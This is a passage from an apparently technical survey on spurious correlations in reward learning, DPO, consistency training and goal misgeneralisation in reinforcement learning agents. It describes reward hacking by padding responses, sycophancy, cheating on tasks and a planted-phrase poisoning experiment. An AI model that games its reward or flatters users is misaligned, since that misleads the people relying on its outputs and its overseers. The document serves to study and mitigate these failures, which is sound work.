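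Chosen responses often differ from rejected ones in ways other than quality. For example, they may be longer, have tidier formatting or agree with what the user said. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* names verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as shortcuts that reward models exploit.

A reward model that relies on length can do more damage than a bird classifier that relies on the background. The classifier fails only when its inputs happen to include ducks in meadows. But a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, and padding a response is easier than improving it. Training can therefore make padding far more common than it was in the original comparisons, which is an example of reward hacking.

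### When the better response is always the longer one

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a × quality + b × length. In each of 100 training pairs, one response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. Annotators pick that response in 90 of the pairs.

Reward models usually train on the loss −ln σ(m), where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. In these pairs, m is always a + b or its negative, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights and is lowest when that sum is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The model therefore fits the comparisons equally well whether it puts all the weight on quality, all of it on length, or half on each.

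Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same rate and stops at 1.10 each. The reward model then predicts that a response will win 75% of comparisons if it is equally good but one unit longer, or if it is one unit worse but two units longer.

Now add a single tied pair, in which the responses are equally good but one is a unit longer. Counting the pair as half a win for each response gives the loss

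−½ [ln σ(b) + ln σ(−b)],

whose slope is ½ tanh(b/2), or 0.25 at b = 1.10. That slope is the average of two opposing ones. A win for the longer response would raise b by 0.25 times the step size, but a win for the shorter one would lower it by 0.75 times the step size, because the model gave that result a lower probability.

With a step size of 1, training on the tied pair lowers the length weight from 1.10 to 0.85 and doesn't change the quality weight. The sum of the weights is then too small for the ordinary pairs, and refitting them raises both weights by about 0.12, to 1.22 for quality and 0.97 for length. If this continues, training ends with 2.20 on quality and 0 on length, the only weights that minimise both losses. The ordinary pairs determine only the sum of the weights, so one tied pair can determine how that sum is divided without worsening the model's fit to the ordinary pairs.

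### When more comparisons do not help

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a large collection of real preference data generally does not separate quality from length, although the better response is sometimes the shorter one. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. A response's score is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the language model and its probability under a fixed reference model.

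They work out which weights DPO reaches with unlimited data, for a model whose scores are weighted sums of features and whose score differences stay small. If quality and length each differ by exactly one unit in every pair, their solution gives length a weight of

(2/β) × (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ_c is the average difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response, μ_s is the average difference in length, and ρ is the correlation between the two differences.

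Suppose the better response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, so that ρ = 0.6. Annotators pick the better response in 94% of the pairs where it is longer and 75% of the pairs where it is shorter. Then μ_c is 0.8 and μ_s is 0.6, which gives quality a weight of 0.69 and length a weight of 0.19, in units of 2/β. As with the bird photographs, more data of the same kind would not change these weights.

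Under Moya and colleagues' theorem, spurious features "generically" get a nonzero weight whenever μ_s or ρ differs from zero. There is an exception, however. If annotators judge by quality alone and pick the better response 90% of the time whatever its length, μ_s is 0.48, exactly ρμ_c, and the length weight is zero. The problem that more data cannot fix therefore arises when length predicts the annotators' choices beyond what the model's measure of quality explains. This can happen because annotators like long responses for their own sake or because the model measures quality badly. Both are common enough that the exception probably matters little in practice.

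Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the winner at random. Winners and losers then have the same average length, so the added pairs don't favour long responses, and any weight on length raises the loss on these pairs. In the example, when they make up a quarter of the data, the length weight falls from 0.19 to 0.12 and the quality weight rises from 0.69 to 0.73. Length keeps some weight this time because the other three quarters of the data still reflect the annotators' preference for longer responses.

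### Choosing hotels

Moya and colleagues tested tie training by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, choose between two invented hotels. Only price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees correlated with how good the hotel was in training. For the ties, they picked pairs of hotels that were nearly equal in value but differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details. The baseline was DPO on the ordinary pairs alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

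| | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Tie training did not reduce accuracy on the original kind of data, and it recovered most of the accuracy that DPO lost when the correlation was reversed. Oddly, the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. This may be because the model's remaining weights on different irrelevant details had opposite signs. Their effects would then partly cancel when the details moved together, in either direction, but not when each varied independently.

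Some ties affect training much more than others, because the slope ½ tanh(b/2) is zero when the model scores both responses equally and grows with the difference between the scores. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, picked the ties on which its two scores differed most, and trained a new model on the ordinary pairs and those ties. They used the same small language model and reversed the correlations in the test. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

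They also ran a less artificial experiment on pairs of real responses in which the safer one was always preferred. They inserted emojis so that the safer response usually had more of them in training and fewer in testing, and made ties by pairing a safe response with the same response without emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

Selecting ties by score difference could backfire on natural data. If one response in a supposed tie is better, a good model will score it higher, so the selection would favour pairs that are not ties. The experiments reveal little about this risk because the experimenters made each tie by altering only features they knew to be irrelevant.

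*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a more forceful use of ties. In each tie, the method picks the response that the known style bias disfavors as the winner, instead of choosing at random. It then weights the ties so that the average style difference between winners and losers over all the data is zero. Random labels leave the bias of the ordinary pairs in place but still work if the designer has misjudged its size. Exact cancellation removes that average bias but not the correlation between style and content. In the length example, full training after exact cancellation would give length a negative weight, so the method must limit how far training goes.

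Tie training does not require anyone to name the spurious features, as long as some tied pairs differ in them. But someone has to recognise when two responses are equally good, and an annotator who likes long responses may call a long, weak response equal to a short, strong one. In the first example, if the annotator tied a response with one that is one unit worse and one unit longer, training would set both weights to 1.10, the same values as training without any tie. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build tied pairs on a large scale.

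### Writing comparisons to order

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference data collected by observation have inherent limits, and recommends targeted interventions when gathering them. CROME, the method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, makes such interventions with a language model. It has four steps:

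1. The language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so the differences between them should not affect the score.
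4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on these and the original comparisons, using the pairwise loss and the tie loss.

CROME can also be used without anyone naming the spurious features. It assumes that a language model can name the core features and change them one at a time. Changing only one feature is hard, since making an answer clearer may also change its length. The third step therefore uses the rewritten answers as well as the originals.

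Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewriting. They compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The reward models are built on Gemma-2-9B-IT and compare two answers directly.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
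|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| CROME | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Across six combinations of three base models and two kinds of reward model, CROME's average score was between 1.1 and 5.5 points higher than RRM's. The gain came mostly from safety and reasoning. On the hard chat questions, CROME did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations.

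A model's average can improve even if the model still relies on irrelevant features. reWordBench tests for this more directly by altering the benchmark's items without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME did better than the other models on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes therefore remained, and CROME already had much of its advantage on the original items.

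Each reward model also picked the best of several answers written by a language model, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick 28.0% of the time and RRM's 14.1% of the time, and judged the rest ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Flaws in a reward model's scores can do more harm when it picks from more answers, so it is encouraging that CROME kept its lead of about two to one.

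The ties with unrelated questions only teach the reward model that length should not matter when neither answer is relevant. A flexible model could learn just that and still reward length among relevant answers, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor was invariant only near its training data. An alternative avoids this problem by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, this alternative did best on reWordBench, and the ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every version with ties was more robust than training on the rewritten answers alone.

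### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, adds no new comparisons. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into a part meant to be causal and a part meant to be non-causal. Four pressures shape the split:

- The score depends only on the causal part, which trains on the usual pairwise loss.
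- A penalty limits how much information the causal part keeps.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from the two parts together, which stops the model from simply discarding information.
- An adversary, a small extra network, tries to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part. The method reverses the adversary's gradient when updating the rest of the network, so training removes whatever the adversary can use.

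The baselines were a standard reward model, GoalRM, which learns by contrasting good and bad responses, and InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation without splitting it. In the main test, a reward model learned to rank solutions to maths problems, and a language model then trained on its scores. Each cell gives percent accuracy, first on problems like those in training and then on five other benchmarks.

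| | Reward model picks the better solution | Language model solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on scores | – | 66.9 / 80.0 |
| Standard reward model | 67.9 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 72.5 / 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 74.0 / 89.6 |

The InfoRM row shows how training on a reward model's scores can amplify a flaw in it. InfoRM ranked solutions almost as well as the standard reward model, but the language model trained on its scores lost 19 points on familiar problems and 30 on the others. InfoRM's scores did not fall during training, even as the language model's answers got worse. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when another model is trained to maximise its scores.

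Yang and colleagues also tested for reliance on a planted phrase. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset and to 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test set, 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones had the phrase. Accuracy was lower than after training on unaltered data by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 8.9 for GoalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

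In a separate check on the maths solutions, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, while the baselines strongly favoured shorter solutions. A correction that assumed reward models always favour long responses would have made those baselines worse.

However, CausalRM's training does not specify which features are causal. A planted phrase that predicts the annotators' choices lowers the causal part's loss, and the adversary discourages the non-causal part from encoding it. If quality and length always agreed, only the limit on information could lead the method to favor one over the other. Lin and colleagues' theorem that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant feature also applies to preferences. So the planted-phrase result is good evidence that CausalRM can help, but its objective does not explain why it left the phrase out, and it might learn another shortcut.

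### Groups of people and levels of difficulty

Researchers first applied group DRO to preference training to serve different groups of people. Annotators from different countries, for example, may prefer different responses, and ordinary training suits the largest groups best. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues proposed group robust preference optimisation, which applies the worst-group objective to DPO. Like group DRO on images, the method needs group labels. It improved performance for the worst-served groups on data about opinions around the world.

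That is a different aim from removing a shortcut. If annotators in every country like long responses, grouping by country doesn't remove the weight on length, just as grouping the bird photographs by season left the background rule in place. To break the correlation, the designer would have to identify length as the problem and group the pairs by whether the chosen response was longer.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) also use group DRO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They train language models on maths problems, grouped by difficulty, with a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the method assigns the problem to a group using a running average of whether any attempt succeeded. Problems change groups as the model improves.

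One version of the method applies group DRO's weighting to these groups. The other keeps the total number of attempts fixed but moves attempts from problems the model has already solved to problems where its results still vary. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the two versions raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by an average of 10.6% and 10.1%, respectively, compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without them.

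These gains come from directing effort to problems the model can still learn from. The difficulty groups resemble the error set in Just Train Twice, so they could reduce reliance on a shortcut that caused most of the model's failures. But a shortcut that earns the reward makes a problem look easy, so the method moves effort away from that problem.

### When consistency preserves a shortcut

Tie training brings in outside information, because someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. Consistency training relies mainly on the model's own outputs, so it is attractive for needing few or no labels. It trains a model to give the same answer across different samples, prompt wordings or answer formats.

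Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what this does to a model that already behaves badly. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods, for 602 runs in all. Two of the faults came from misleading correlations in the training data:

- In a set of restaurant reviews, mentions of ambiance went with ratings of 3 or 4 in training. The test reversed this link.
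- In a set of arithmetic problems, users proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. In training it always was, so agreeing with the user and checking the sum led to the same reply. In the test, the users were wrong.

Consistency training had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut. Half of the runs weakened it, and for the five methods that train on the model's own outputs, the average change was less than 4 percentage points. The other two methods train a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. One strengthened the shortcut by 9.5 points and the other weakened it by 13.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

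The models' tendency to agree with the user usually increased, and it decreased in only a quarter of the runs. The increase was mostly in models without earlier instruction training. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it averaged 19.8 points in the base versions, while the instruction-tuned versions hardly changed.

A consistency method cannot detect a fault that appears in the same way under every variation it tries. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, and differed much less between models than attempts to cheat on a task did. Consistency training mostly reduced this cheating. The way a method picks its training outputs also mattered. Training on one unselected output per prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged, but having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points.

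Earlier studies had reduced sycophancy with the two methods based on misleading cues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Both methods train the model to match its own behaviour on a plain prompt, which is usually sound in an ordinary model but was often already sycophantic in theirs. They induced all the faults artificially, so the size of the effect in deployed models is uncertain. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

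## Robust training and the goals an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it earns more reward from its environment. Rewards, like labels, can be correlated with the wrong thing. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training. Going to the corner then earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. The corner is a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour elsewhere. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will still navigate unfamiliar mazes well, but it will go to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

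This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as a mouse getting stuck against a wall. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They define goals by behaviour alone. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment, but its actions are better explained as pursuing some reward than as following a policy that optimises nothing.

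Their best-known example is CoinRun, an arcade game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

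In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape.

### Levels where the two goals disagree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied when training rules out a proxy goal. They call each complete layout of the environment a level. V(π; θ) is the return of policy π in level θ, meaning its total reward there, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret is the gap between that return and the best possible one:

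G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount C. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there. Training can penalise pursuit of the proxy only on distinguishing levels, so they have the same role as the conflicting groups in the bird photographs.

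Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and β the corresponding share in use. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the optimiser may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in use and earns a true return there more than βC below the best possible.

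The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, a policy that always goes to the corner gets an average return of 0.99, while the best policy gets 1.00. An optimiser that stops within 1% of the best return may therefore stop at the corner policy. If the corner policy is then deployed in mazes where the cheese is in the corner only 10% of the time, its average return falls to 0.10.

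The theorem shows that training may end at the corner policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the training procedure tends to find. As with the sharp birds, the intended policy is the best one even in training, but only by a small margin. A perfect optimiser would reject the corner policy if even one maze in a million distinguished it from the intended policy.

### Minimising the worst regret

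The alternative is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over the levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret under it. This objective, minimax expected regret, is a form of DRO in which the uncertainty set contains every mixture of levels and regret takes the place of the loss.

According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the share of distinguishing levels there. In this setting the policy can see the whole layout, so one policy can act optimally in every level, and the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. With ε = 0.01, this excludes the corner policy, which has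 a regret of 1 in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner.

The proof is short because most of the theorem's conclusion is already built into the objective. It is also much harder to get within 1% of the best worst case than within 1% of the best average, so the two theorems do not compare equal amounts of optimisation. The guarantee also depends on the adversary being good at finding high-regret levels. If it can miss the highest regret by η, the guaranteed shortfall grows from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner could have an η of 1, which leaves no guarantee.

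The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. Its best strategy is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 in each. The worst-case regret cannot fall below 0.5, so reducing a regret of 0.4 in any other level does not improve the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the objective that goes on to reduce regret in those other levels.

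### A maze that nobody can solve

Some mazes have walls all the way around the cheese, so no agent can reach it. Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest would favor these mazes, even though the agent can't learn to solve them.

| | Return of corner policy | Return of cheese policy | Regret of corner policy | Regret of cheese policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
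| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a worst-case return of 0, which they get when the cheese is walled off, so an objective based on the lowest return ranks them equally. But their worst-case regrets are 1 and 0. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze because no policy could have done better. Comparing a policy's return with the best possible return serves the same purpose as the allowance for a hard environment in Arjovsky and colleagues' version of worst-case training.

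Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on low-return levels. In most runs of the corner task, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

### Three maze tasks

The main experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid and three pairs of goals:

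- In "cheese in the corner", the true goal is the cheese and the proxy is the corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese. The network's input shows the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the dish the easier cue.
- In "keys and chests", the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

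The baseline, domain randomisation, trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps changing the training levels. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) stores and trains on the levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

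The experiments ran each regret-based method with two measures of regret. One used the best possible return in each maze, which a graph algorithm computed exactly. The other used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share each approach needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

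| | Domain randomisation | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 1% for all four versions, less for some |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | below 1% for most versions |
| Keys and chests | 10% | 0.001% for ACCEL with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation |

ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust on all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based versions. Maps of performance by cheese position showed places where a trained mouse still failed to find the cheese.

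The policies do appear to have failed because they learned the wrong goal. Those that did badly on distinguishing levels did well on ordinary ones, and they scored highly on the proxy goal even though they had never received a reward for it.

Two further experiments on the dish task fit the theory. The first trained domain randomisation for longer than the usual 200 million steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralising, as expected if longer training brings the policy closer to the best average return. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The second experiment varied how many times the input showed the dish. When the dish appeared only once, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing levels. Repeating the dish made domain randomisation much more likely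 to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

### Reward, levels and regret estimates

These results depend on three assumptions, which are close relatives of the conditions for any robustness constraint to remove a correlation.

The first is that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If the reward function also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the corner policy would have no regret and the adversary would have no high-regret levels to find. The maze rewards were correct by construction, but a reward model may be least reliable in situations its training data hardly covered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different approach, in which an agent kept learning in levels with the coin in new places but received no reward information there.

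The second assumption is that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels. PLR can only store levels that the training distribution generates, so it can't help if none of them is distinguishing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even without any distinguishing levels in the original distribution. The researchers didn't have to specify that the corner was the proxy, but they did need a simulator in which the cheese could move. If the simulator could vary only the walls and the mouse's starting place, searching would not expose the corner policy.

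The third is that regret can be estimated, and the method failed here on keys and chests. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the mouse always spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest before time runs out. The best possible return is 3, ignoring the discount, so the mouse's regret is 2. But the estimate is the highest return the mouse has achieved in that level minus its average return, so if it has never opened more than one chest there, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0. An ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages two has an estimated regret of 1, so the adversary favors that level.

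The estimate therefore tends to be too low where the agent has never found the right behaviour, which is where the adversary is most needed. These levels contain so few chests that high returns are hard to reach by chance. ACCEL did even worse than PLR here, probably because its edits let it follow the faulty estimates further. The exact calculation avoids the problem by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, but a designer who could compute the best return in a realistic task would already have much of the solution.

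### What a robust agent must know

An agent that does well under many different shifts cannot rely only on correlations that happened to hold in training. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The theorem has these premises:

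- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, and includes every common cause of two or more of them. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent makes a decision that does not affect any variable on which its utility depends, as when a classifier labels a photograph. The utility function is known and stays the same.
- No single decision is best whatever the state of the environment.
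- The agent has a regret of at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to 0. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions under all these shifts determine the exact causal model of everything that affects its utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The exceptions require precise coincidences among the probabilities and utilities, which a randomly chosen environment has zero probability of having.

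### Recovering the model from decisions

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for an infection without examining them. She scores 1 for treating an infected patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. Under the first distribution shift, every patient has been vaccinated and 20% of them are infected, so it is best not to treat. Under the second, every patient has been deliberately infected, so it is best to treat.

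Now mix the two, so that each patient comes from the first shift with probability q and from the second with probability 1 − q. The expected scores are

no treatment: 0.8q,

treatment: 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q.

They are equal at q = 0.625, so a doctor who makes the best decisions will change her decision at that point. An observer who knows how she scores but knows nothing about the infection can work out the 20% from 0.625.

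If the first shift leaves every patient unvaccinated instead, and she switches at q = 0.833, the infection rate is 40%. The shifts changed only vaccination, so vaccination must affect infection. If the first shift leaves vaccination as it normally is, and she switches at 0.714, the overall rate is 30%, so half of all patients are normally vaccinated. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

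A doctor with a regret of up to 0.04 could switch anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.65, so the observer could only place the infection rate between 17% and 23%. A vaccine that changed the rate by less than 6 percentage points might appear to have no effect.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts. Together, the two results imply that no algorithm can guarantee low regret under every such shift if it cannot tell from the training data whether the label causes the input or the reverse. Lin and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for pooled data, although theirs concerns invariant features.

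Aiming for low regret also differs from aiming to ignore a spurious feature. In the original bird example, the shape rule has a regret of 5 points on the training mix, where following the background would do better. An agent with low regret under every known shift would have learned when the correlation holds, so it would use the background on the training mix and drop it where the match was poor.

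### Limits and later extensions

The premises require low regret under every intervention on every relevant variable, which few agents, if any, achieve. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem also does not cover the mazes, because the mouse's actions change its position and so affect its reward. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such sequential decisions in 2025. The same paper points out that the earlier theorems treat the agent as a function of a known task or domain. It studies agents that see only their own history, so any knowledge of the task or domain has to be in their memory. Richens and Everitt had argued that coping with unknown shifts is at least as hard as coping with known ones, and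 so requires at least the same knowledge.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a companion result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. It makes an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their actions, because these agents can be optimal without learning how the environment changes from one state to the next.

In these theorems, "learned" means only that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The network need not store the model in a recognisable form or use it when deciding.

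### What a causal model reveals about goals

If an agent has low regret for the intended goal under every shift, it cannot be pursuing a proxy that gives much worse results under some of them. But the theorem assumes this low regret, and its conclusion is only about what the agent knows. The same argument applies to an agent with low regret for some other goal. If the sequential version of the theorem holds for mazes, a mouse that reached the corner efficiently under a wide enough range of changes would also need an accurate causal model of whatever affected its route.

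By the converse theorem, an accurate causal model supports good decisions for any utility function over the same variables. Evidence that an agent understands its environment is therefore not evidence that it has the intended goal.

An observer who mistakes the goal can also infer the wrong model. Suppose the doctor gives herself 2 points instead of 1 for treating an infected patient. With vaccinated patients in the first shift, she now switches at q = 0.833. An observer who assumed the original scoring would conclude that 40% of vaccinated patients have the infection, when the true figure is 20%.

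Another test could reveal the difference. If the observer sets every patient's infection status and tells the doctor only what share is infected, her beliefs about the vaccine no longer matter. She would start treating at an infection rate of one half under the original scoring and one third under the new scoring. At a rate of 40%, the two goals would therefore lead to different decisions, as they do in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner.
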